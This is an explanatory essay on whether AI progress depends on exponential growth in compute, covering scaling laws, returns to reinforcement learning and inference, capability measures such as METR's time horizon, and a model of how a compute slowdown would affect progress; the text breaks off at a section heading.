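# Does AI progress need exponential growth in compute, and how much depends on that growth continuing?

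## The argument and the terms it uses

In artificial intelligence (AI), compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to build or run a system. The most capable systems today are large language models, which are programs with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers tune these parameters on vast bodies of text until the program can hold a conversation, write software or prove a theorem. This takes an enormous number of operations on specialised chips. Since 2020, the compute used to build the leading language models has grown about fivefold every year, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, last updated on November 5, 2026. The models' capabilities have risen over the same period.

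Many people in the industry conclude from this record that progress needs the growth to continue, and some add that survival depends on it. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* describes the belief as a series of bets that ever-steeper curves will keep improving the technology, raising demand for it and supplying the chips, power and data it consumes. The usual reply is that other exponential trends have flattened sooner or later, including Moore's law, the long run of steady improvement in computer chips, which met physical limits. AI's curve will probably flatten too, but the outcome depends on when, because flattening after two more doublings would lead to a very different world than flattening after twenty.

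### Three uses of compute

Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Researchers write large totals in powers of ten, so 1e25 FLOP means 10 to the power 25 operations, or ten million billion billion. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 model, released in March 2023, took about 2e25 FLOP to train.

Training compute is the compute a developer uses to produce one finished model. Experimental compute goes into trial runs that test ideas for better models. Developers need these trials because a large training run is long and expensive, and a flaw in the method would waste it. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a company wants to know its algorithm is right before it commits to the large run. Inference compute is used to run the finished model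 each time somebody uses it.

The clearest figures on how a developer divides its compute are for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew about 17-fold in two years, from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips (a common AI processor) at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. In 2025 research and development took roughly half of that capacity and inference took the other half. In 2024 research and development took the larger share, and most of it went to experiments. Final training runs, which supply nearly all the historical figures on compute, therefore accounted for less than half of what OpenAI used that year. A claim that progress needs "more compute" can refer to experiments, final training runs or inference, and the three need not grow together.

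### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and loss

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), regards pretraining as the main source of a model's intelligence and says later techniques mostly make use of that intelligence.

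Researchers judge pretraining by its loss, the model's average error in predicting text it has not seen. The model assigns a probability to every possible continuation at each point in the text, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one quarter gives 1.39, and certainty in the right continuation gives zero, so lower is better. Some publications report the loss as log-perplexity, where perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would leave the model just as uncertain. Losses are comparable only when measured on the same text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) could compare 13 OpenAI models because OpenAI had tested them all on one fixed sample of its own code.

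In reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards successful answers or actions, making similar behaviour more likely. The method needs a way to tell success from failure. It has driven large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the result, but is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Pretraining loss does not measure these later gains, so finding out what a finished model can do requires testing it on tasks.

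### Two measures of capability

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produces a widely cited measure called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then has the model attempt the same tasks, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes.

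The number measures how difficult the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them much faster than a person would. The chance of success also varies widely among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Most of the tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and models do worse on messier work. In May 2026, METR considered values above 16 hours unreliable on the set of tasks it was then using. Its update that November added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

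The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more ground. It combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score, so that researchers can compare models that never sat the same tests. Epoch AI borrows the method from educational testing. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, all of which a statistical procedure estimates together from the results:

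expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When capability equals difficulty, the model should score 50%. The slope determines how fast scores rise around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI are benchmarks with the same estimated difficulty, but a model that moves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The index's zero point and units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed them by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Flaws in the benchmarks also affect the index. Developers can tune a model to do well on particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI acknowledges that this may inflate some scores.

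### How fast training compute has grown

Training compute has grown exponentially for well over a decade. Epoch AI puts the growth since 2010 at 4.4x a year across AI models generally, mostly because developers spent more and partly because hardware improved. For frontier language models, the largest of their time, compute has grown 5x a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Estimates put training compute at 3e23 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and 5e25 FLOP for Google's Gemini Ultra in December 2023. The largest publicly known training run, according to Epoch AI, is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP, or some 1,700 times the compute of GPT-3.

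The trend is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. Multiplying GPT-3's compute by 4 each year gives 1e25 FLOP by the date of GPT-4's release, multiplying by 5 gives 3e25, and the estimate lies between the two. The current growth rate is uncertain, though. Its 90% interval runs from 4x to 6x a year, and over six years those two rates lead to totals more than tenfold apart. Growth at the frontier also seems to have slowed around 2018. Epoch AI suggests a possible reason, without much confidence: early researchers were using only a small part of the computing power already available, and runs beyond about 1e22 FLOP required large dedicated clusters of chips. The size of the slowdown depends on which models one counts. Growth after 2018 is 4.2x a year without two exceptionally large game-playing systems from the AlphaGo family, and 3.3x with them.

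Chip supply has grown more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. If both trends continued for long, the largest runs would have to use a growing share of the world's chips or keep getting longer. Epoch AI found that they have lengthened by about 1.4x a year since 2020.

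### Effective compute

Developers have also improved algorithmic efficiency, meaning that better methods and data let them reach a given level of performance with fewer operations. For example, in 2012 an image-recognition model called AlexNet set a record on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and the compute needed to match that result has since fallen by a factor of about three each year. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. A developer whose methods have become three times as efficient can do roughly as much as one with three times as many chips and the old methods.

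*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, splits the growth of effective compute into three factors. The factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and each factor's logarithm measures its contribution to the total growth.

| Factor | Growth per year | Powers of ten per year (rounded) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
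| Spending on hardware | 2.5x | 0.40 | 38% |
| Hardware performance per dollar | 1.5x | 0.18 | 17% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3x | 0.48 | 45% |
| Effective compute | 11.25x | 1.05 | 100% |

Genewein and colleagues round the product down to 10x a year. At that rate, effective compute would grow a thousandfold in three years and ten-billionfold in ten. They call the estimate conservative, and other figures give a higher rate. In Epoch AI's data, the cost of training frontier models rises 3.5x a year and chip performance per dollar rises 1.49x. Multiplied together, these give 5.2x a year, close to the measured growth in training compute. A threefold annual gain from algorithms would bring the growth in effective compute to nearly 16x a year. The algorithmic factor is the least certain of the three. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate of 6x, which would double their total.

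With spending frozen, the remaining factors of 1.5 and 3 would still give growth of 4.5x a year, and with physical compute frozen, algorithms alone would give 3x. Both figures assume that the factors are independent. If researchers find better algorithms by running large experiments, freezing the supply of chips would slow algorithmic progress too.

### Growth in an input and growth in its results

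A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. Exponential growth in compute does not by itself determine how fast capability grows. Genewein and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. Under diminishing returns, exponential growth in effective compute might produce only linear gains in capability. If capability were proportional to effective compute, it would also grow exponentially. If AI systems took over enough of AI research, the growth rate itself could rise over time, at least until some bottleneck lowered it.

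Which of these has happened so far depends partly on the measure. The best models' ECI scores have risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through intermediate steps before they answer) appeared. The time horizon has grown exponentially, doubling about every four months by Newsroom America's account of METR's original plot. The two findings are compatible, because 5 ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when Epoch AI launched the index. At that rate, 14 points a year would be 2.8 doublings, or about a sevenfold increase.

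Neither scale is the single correct one. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that equal multiples of the time horizon are not equally hard steps. Two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for the models, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Someone who cares about scientific discoveries or company revenue would need yet another scale.

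The capability gained from a given increase in compute can also change. Models without the reasoning step improved by only 6 points a year on the ECI, while the frontier has improved by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI describes training compute as growing at a single rate of 5x a year since 2020, so that growth alone cannot explain why progress sped up.

### The argument in four premises

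The case for continued growth in compute rests on four claims:

1. Gains in capability depend on growth in effective compute.
2. Other inputs, such as better algorithms, more data or automated research, cannot replace physical compute.
3. Physical compute can keep growing exponentially.
4. If the growth stops, something of existential weight is lost.

The first claim has considerable historical support. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade came from larger scale. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data and compute, describe a similar dependence. But effective compute includes algorithmic efficiency, so if better algorithms could supply the whole increase, the first claim could be true even if physical compute didn't need to grow. The argument relies on the second claim to rule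 this out.

History is less help in judging what AI developers could achieve without more chips, because compute and algorithmic efficiency rose together. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* notes that algorithms have improved alongside compute growth, not in place of it, and that faster algorithmic progress would probably encourage developers to use more compute. But this describes what companies do when chips are plentiful. What they could achieve without more chips affects whether a software intelligence explosion is possible, in which AI systems speed up progress by improving AI software while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers such an explosion more likely than he used to, though he still finds it plausible that a shortage of compute for experiments would hinder it.

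The third claim is about the supply of money, electricity and chips. Keeping up the recent pace takes exponentially increasing amounts of capital, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). If the money or electricity runs out, the growth in compute will end, no matter how much depends on it.

The fourth claim depends on what "existential" means, and people use the word in three senses. For a company, it refers to staying in business. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, and the largest developers are planning infrastructure that costs far more than their current profits. A company in that position may fail if its models stop improving, or if a competitor's improve faster. For a state, the word refers to national security, specifically the fear that a rival with more compute will gain a decisive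 advantage in weapons, intelligence or cyber operations. For humanity, it refers to what philosophers call existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential.

A threat in one of these senses need not be a threat in another. If a leading AI company went bankrupt, its chips, researchers and competitors would remain, and the country's security might hardly change. A state can fall behind a rival without any loss to humanity's long-term prospects. In the third sense, it isn't clear whether slower growth in compute would be a threat or a safeguard. Some people think advanced AI is needed to cure diseases and avert catastrophes, so stopping would forfeit an enormous future. Others expect the main danger to come from advanced AI itself and think survival requires slower growth in compute.

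## Why each step of progress has cost several times more compute

Between GPT-3 in 2020 and Grok 4 in 2025, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about 1,700-fold. Under the best-known early scaling law, that increase lowers a model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, by only about 31%.

### The power law of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model reads. They found that loss follows a power law in model size, in data and in compute, as long as the other inputs do not hold the model back. For compute, the law is:

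L(C) = (C_c / C)^0.050

L is the loss on unseen text. C is the training compute, assuming the developer divides it optimally between a larger model and longer training. C_c is a fitted constant of about 2.7e28 FLOP that sets the height of the curve. It has no deeper meaning, since its value depends on how text is split into tokens. The exponent, 0.050, determines how much the loss falls as compute increases. The laws for parameters and data have the same form, with exponents of 0.076 and 0.095.

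The constant cancels out when we compare two compute budgets, so multiplying compute by k multiplies the loss by k^(−0.050). Doubling compute lowers the loss by 3.4%, and a tenfold increase lowers it by 11%. To halve the loss, k^0.050 must equal 2, so k must be 2^20, or about a million.

### The Chinchilla formula of 2022

A pure power law sends the loss towards zero, which cannot happen with real text. No model can know for certain which name a novelist will pick for a character. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the curve would have to flatten at some point, though they saw no sign of it in their data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the limit into the formula. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted:

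L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 estimates the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because the text itself is partly unpredictable. The term with N is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the term with D is the loss added by limited training. These two terms make up the reducible loss, which is the part that more compute can remove.

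Training takes about 6ND operations. Each token costs roughly two operations per parameter when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training process works out how to adjust the parameters. With a fixed budget, then, a model twice as large can read only half as many tokens. The best split is the one where shifting a little compute from size to data, or back, no longer lowers the loss. Setting the derivative to zero shows that this happens when 0.34 times the size term equals 0.28 times the data term. Along that line N and D both grow roughly as the square root of compute, and both error terms shrink at the same rate:

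reducible loss ∝ C^(−0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28)) = C^(−0.154)

Ten times the compute therefore removes about 30% of the reducible loss. Halving it takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90 times more.

### Why one formula gives a million and the other 90

The 2020 factor is the increase in compute needed to halve the whole loss, including the part that no model can remove, while the 2022 factor is the increase needed to halve only the reducible part. Hoffmann and colleagues used the budget of Gopher, an earlier language model trained with 5.76e23 FLOP, as their main comparison. At that budget, the 2022 formula gives a best possible loss of about 1.93, of which 0.24 is reducible. Ninety times more compute would halve the reducible part to 0.12 but lower the total by only 6%, to 1.81.

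| Increase in compute | Total loss, 2020 law | Reducible loss, 2022 formula | Total loss, 2022 formula, starting from Gopher's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | −3.4% | −10% | −1.3% |
| 10x | −11% | −30% | −3.7% |
| 100x | −21% | −51% | −6.3% |
| 1,000,000x | −50% | −88% | −11% |

At large budgets, the 2022 formula therefore predicts slower improvement in total loss than the 2020 law does, even though its figure of 90 is far lower than the 2020 law's million. A law without a floor can fit small models well because most of their loss is still reducible. At budgets near 2e20 FLOP, total loss falls about as fast under the 2022 formula as under the 2020 law. At Gopher's budget, the 2022 formula predicts less than half that rate.

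The studies also trained their models differently. During training, developers gradually reduce the size of each adjustment to the parameters, following a schedule, and much of the final improvement comes as the adjustments get small. Kaplan and colleagues used one fixed schedule for all their models. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that the loss measured partway through such a run is higher than a shorter run with its own schedule would reach. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also traces the error to the early part of unfinished runs. As a result, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using extra compute mostly to make models larger. With ten times the compute, they advised making the model 5.5 times as large and using only 1.8 times as much data, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing each about 3.2 times.

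They tested the advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and outperformed it on a wide range of tasks. Models of that period had wasted some of their training compute, and dividing it better between parameters and tokens improved results without using more. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but it minimises only the training loss for a given amount of training compute. A developer that expects heavy use may prefer to train a smaller model for longer, because it is cheaper to run. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model that uses 35 billion of its trillion parameters on any one token and was trained on 30 trillion tokens in its main training phase, or more than 850 for each parameter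 in use.

The fitted numbers are less exact than they look. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that reconstructed part of the original data, disputed their confidence intervals. Small changes in the exponents also have a large effect on the factor of 90, which would fall to about 50 if both exponents were 0.35. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats such laws as local descriptions whose slope can differ between experimental settings. The general shape has held up better than the constants. In 2026 Microsoft AI still fitted a constant plus a power of compute to a series of small models before deciding which design changes to keep in its large one.

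### Why steady progress needs exponential growth

In both formulas, the improvement depends on the ratio of new compute to old compute. To improve by the same percentage every year, a developer must therefore multiply its compute by the same factor every year, which is exponential growth.

If a developer adds a fixed amount of compute each year, each year's improvement is smaller than the last. Suppose it starts with one unit and adds one unit a year. Its compute doubles in the first year, grows by half in the second and grows by a tenth in the tenth. Under the 2020 law, loss falls by 3.4% in the first year, 2% in the second and 0.5% in the tenth. With the actual growth of about 5x a year, the same law gives a fall of nearly 8% every year. At that growth rate, the 2022 formula gives a fall of 22% a year in the reducible part of the loss, which would halve that part about every three years.

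Benchmark scores often behave similarly in the middle of their range, rising by roughly the same number of points each time compute increases tenfold. Because this relationship is logarithmic, exponential growth in compute produces a linear rise in scores over time, like the recent rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### Two conclusions from the same curve

One conclusion is that compute must keep growing exponentially for AI progress to stay steady. On this view, progress is linear, and people who expect exponential improvement mistake the normal pace for a plateau. Because returns are logarithmic, more compute always brings some further progress, but if growth in compute slows, progress slows in proportion. If spending froze and only chip performance per dollar kept rising, by about 1.5x a year, physical compute would contribute to progress at a quarter of its present rate. Even this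 is an advantage few technologies have had, since a larger budget does not reliably make most products better.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord draws the opposite conclusion in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), arguing that exponential growth in compute yields too little improvement. He defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so under the 2020 law compute must rise as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists usually count a problem as tractable if the compute it requires grows as a power of the problem's size, but they rarely have in mind powers above three. When benchmark scores follow the logarithm of compute, the compute required rises exponentially with the score, a pattern typical of brute force. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and Ord notes that people in any other field would certainly hope for a noticeable improvement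 from 70 times the resources.

Ord also argues that although better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of three each year, the next step still takes the same multiple of compute as before. This is a sound point about returns to resources, but it matters less for the pace of progress, because savings that compound every year are themselves an exponential input and add to effective compute just as more chips do. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), for example, reports that a new training recipe reached the capabilities of the company's previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute.

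In *Scaling AI*, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University worked through a similar case in dollars. It calculated that raising a computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the pass rate of AI-written programs from about 65% to 75%. A billion-dollar model would reach only about 80%, and a trillion-dollar model 90%. The gain from each tenfold increase in spending thus fell from ten percentage points to five, then to a little over three. Record pass rates had already exceeded those projections when CSET published them, because users had found better ways to apply existing models. CSET also saw early signs that diminishing returns were slowing the growth of the largest training runs, but that growth has not slowed, according to Epoch AI's figures.

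Ord accepts that developers could have good reasons to keep scaling. When the scaling laws appeared, a large company could still afford a training run thousands of times larger than any before it, and the possible benefits included replacing more than half of all human labour. The dispute is therefore mainly about what the next step is worth, which the loss formulas don't measure. If each step costs ten times as much as the last and brings in more than ten times the value, even very steep costs can pay for themselves, but if the value only doubles, investors will give up after a few steps.

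### A small fall in loss can matter a great deal

Loss is an average over every token in the test text, and most tokens are easy. After "the United States of", almost any model predicts the next word. A few tokens are much harder, such as the step in a proof where the writer chooses the right method. Suppose one token in a hundred is this hard, and a better model raises the probability of the right continuation from 1% to 50% on those tokens alone. The average loss falls by only 0.04, or about 2% of a loss of 1.93, even though the model now gets the decisive step right half the time instead of almost never.

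Many uses also have thresholds. If an automatic translator improves from a serious mistake on every page to one every thousand pages, a human may no longer need to check everything. Errors also compound in long tasks, so a modest gain in reliability can greatly extend the length of task that a model completes. CSET similarly argues that relatively small improvements may unlock capabilities valuable or dangerous enough for governments to act on. Forethought accepts that financial returns may rise quickly even while technical measures of quality rise slowly. If returns grew faster than spending, that would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can.

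This reply weakens the inference that a small change in loss means a small change in the world, but it doesn't show that the next tenfold increase in compute will bring a valuable ability. The same fall in average loss could come from better prediction of dates, spelling or website menus, which would make little difference to users. Kaplan and colleagues did find that improvements carried over to other kinds of text, where loss was higher by a roughly constant amount, so the gains were at least broad. But predicting which abilities will appear, and when, requires tests of those abilities.

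### Returns to reinforcement learning

The loss formulas cover pretraining, and Ord estimates that the returns to reinforcement learning are much worse. A model learns something from every token in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens before it is told whether it was right. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that reinforcement learning makes less than a ten-thousandth as much information available per FLOP as pretraining.

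His main evidence, as of November 2025, comes from charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models o1 and o3. On AIME, a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised o1's score from about 33% to 66%. Using 100 times more inference compute, which lets the model reason for longer, raised it from about 20% to 80%. The gain from reinforcement learning was about half as large, so going from 20% to 80% that way would take about 10,000 times more compute. The o3 chart fits this estimate: a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute across the two models raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

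Ord then compares this with pretraining, where each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more compute than the last. Earlier studies had estimated that 100 times more training compute improves performance about as much as 1,000 times more inference compute. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many powers of ten as inference for the same gain, one GPT-sized jump takes six powers of ten instead of three, or a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

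The early gains from reinforcement learning took little extra compute because developers started from almost none. When reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only about 9%. Once it uses as much as pretraining, as xAI's July 2025 launch chart suggested it did for Grok 4, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord calculates that a further million-fold increase from Grok 4's level would need five new data centres for every processor xAI used, and five years of the world's electricity. He expected tenfold or hundredfold increases to bring one or two more jumps in reasoning ability, and then no more gains for relatively little compute.

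The million-fold figure is rough. It relies on one company's charts, mostly of results from one competition, and multiplies several approximate conversion rates. If reinforcement learning needed one and a half times as many powers of ten as inference, rather than twice as many, the figure would fall to about 30,000. Ord also assumed that progress from pretraining had stalled, but OpenAI's later record of its pretraining loss contradicts this.

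Direct measurements of reinforcement learning have produced a curve with a ceiling. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time on experiments and fitted an S-shaped formula:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of test problems the model solves after compute C, R₀ is the share it solves at the start, and A is the ceiling on that share. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. In one long run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to results from the first 50,000 processor-hours and correctly predicted the results for the next 50,000.

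If a run starts near 0% and has a ceiling near 100%, going from 20% to 80% multiplies the compute needed by 16^(1/B), so Ord's estimate of a factor of 10,000 implies a B of about 0.3. With that value, gaining 15 percentage points around the middle of the curve takes about seven times more compute, while going from 80% to 95% takes about 180 times more.

The ceiling depends on the method. When Khatri and colleagues calculated the model's final layer with greater numerical precision, the ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. If the fitted curve is right, no amount of compute would have taken the lower-precision method that far. Most other adjustments made training faster without raising the ceiling much, while a larger model raised it substantially. Methods that looked best with little compute sometimes fell behind with more, but Khatri and colleagues found that fitting the curve to the early part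 of a run can still identify which methods scale well.

Companies' own reports from 2026 show no ceiling yet. Meta found that Muse Spark's success rate on its training tasks rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of training steps, and that accuracy on unseen tasks also rose smoothly. Microsoft AI reports the same kind of line over thousands of steps. These results are also compatible with an S-curve, because the middle of an S-curve looks almost straight. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both shapes to two training runs and could often hardly tell them apart. When they continued both runs to nearly twice the compute, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code began to level off. Predictions for coding and planning tasks were less reliable than those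 for mathematics. According to Interconnects' *How to scale RL*, such fits are far from pretraining scaling laws because they mostly predict the end of a run from its beginning.

Outside language models, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, measured the returns to compute in two video-game environments, Starpilot and Craftax. They gave each trained agent an Elo rating, as in chess, by comparing agents' results on the same set of games. Every tenfold increase in compute added about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with ten times the compute would beat its predecessor about four times in five. The raw game scores did not follow a smooth enough trend to predict, and the researchers doubt that every environment has a scaling law.

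Returns to reinforcement learning also seem to depend on pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used chess to study both stages under controlled conditions. A model's pretraining loss predicted how well it would play after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models pretrained on more data improved faster. A fixed exchange rate between the two kinds of compute, like the one in Ord's estimate, is therefore too simple.

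A possible reason is that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to use methods it already has. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes evidence for this view. After reinforcement learning, a model does better on its first few attempts, but the original model often catches up if it gets enough tries. Cheng and colleagues saw this pattern most often in mathematics, where training usually raised the success rate on one attempt but lowered the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts. They also found exceptions, such as BoxNet, a planning task the original model rarely solved, where training raised that share from 34% to 51%. If reinforcement learning does mostly strengthen existing methods, developers cannot simply replace growth in pretraining with more reinforcement learning, because pretraining supplies many of those methods.

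### Returns to inference compute

A developer can also improve results by letting a finished model work for longer. Ord found that raising a score from 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference compute was common across several models and benchmarks, though some levelled off earlier. Companies usually plot such results with compute on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step is a tenfold increase. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord warns that these charts make returns look better than they are, because a straight line means that compute must grow exponentially for scores to rise steadily. Running a model thousands of times and keeping the best answer produces a similar line. Ord guessed that o1 did better than this, but OpenAI's published charts were not enough to settle it.

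A company pays for training once but for inference every time somebody uses the model. The first reasoning models needed perhaps 1% more training than the models they were built on, but Ord attributes most of their improvement to generating roughly 30 times as many tokens per answer. In an extreme early case, running o3 on a puzzle cost about $3,000, when an untrained person would solve it for $3.

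Developers have since found ways to get more from each token. During training, Meta penalised Muse Spark for long reasoning. The model first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to solve the same problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved again by extending its shorter solutions. Meta also runs several copies of the model in parallel on hard problems, which gives better answers with a similar wait, but the extra copies still use compute.

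High costs per answer matter most when people need a new answer every time, as in customer service, and much less when a model only has to find the answer once, as with a proof or a drug. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that logarithmic returns may limit everyday use but suggests that a $100,000 query might solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not.

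## What a slowdown in compute would do to capabilities

If compute grew half as fast as it does now, AI progress would presumably slow too. How much it slowed would depend on whether algorithms kept improving at their current pace. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derived that, under their assumptions, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete.

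Growth rates here are logarithmic, so halving growth of 4x a year gives 2x a year, and the same total growth takes two years instead of one. Similarly, if a time horizon doubled every seven months, halving its growth rate would make it double every fourteen.

### From compute to time horizon

The argument starts from two equations. The first makes the time horizon, Y, depend on effective compute:

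Y = F(A × C)

C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, so their product is effective compute. F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which algorithms improve, and E is experimental compute. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, while β measures how much harder the next improvement is to find once algorithms are good. Economists use an equation of this form to describe how ideas accumulate.

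Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E stays constant, A keeps rising and its growth rate falls towards zero. For A to grow steadily, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast, which happens when:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Steady algorithmic progress therefore requires exponential growth in experimental compute. If the growth rate of experimental compute changes, Whitfill and colleagues expect the rate of algorithmic progress to move halfway to its new level within months.

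Now suppose that a 1% increase in effective compute raises the time horizon by γ%. If training and experimental compute both grow at the rate g, then:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

The 1 in the brackets is the direct effect of larger training runs, and λ/β is the effect of more experiments on algorithms. As long as γ, λ and β stay constant, the time horizon's growth is proportional to the growth of compute.

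Whitfill and colleagues infer from the historical record that γ is constant. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's research compute also grew at a roughly constant rate. If both growth rates are constant, γ must be too. But we can't tell from the record alone whether compute caused the progress, because anything else that grew exponentially in those years would fit equally well. The causal claim depends on the second equation, in which experimental compute is the only input to research. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is contestable and rules out a software intelligence explosion from the outset.

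### A test on two families of models

The first equation, with a constant γ, predicts that the logarithm of the time horizon will rise linearly with the logarithm of compute across models trained with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. Developers usually change algorithms and compute together, so Whitfill and colleagues chose two families whose models differ mainly in size, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores and measured Llama's directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does.

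Whitfill and colleagues had 30 data points covering a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute. They gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, then fitted a single slope to all of them. That slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906).

The points levelled off somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest model had far fewer training tokens per parameter than the smallest. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to calculate the least compute that could have reached each model's loss. Using those figures instead of the actual compute raised the R² to 0.949. A curve fitted better still, with an R² of 0.972, and it bent downwards, which suggests that returns may diminish as compute increases.

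The fitted slope gives a γ of about 0.45. If algorithms stayed the same, ten times the compute would multiply the time horizon by 2.8, and doubling the time horizon would take about 4.6 times the compute. The slope also gives an estimate of 3.5x a year for algorithmic improvement, which is close to earlier estimates but has a very wide 95% interval, from about 2x to 37x.

Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive, because it comes from only two model families. The evidence also bears on only half of the argument, because comparing models with the same algorithms can show how training compute affects the time horizon but not whether experimental compute is what improves algorithms.

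### The forecast under OpenAI's spending plans

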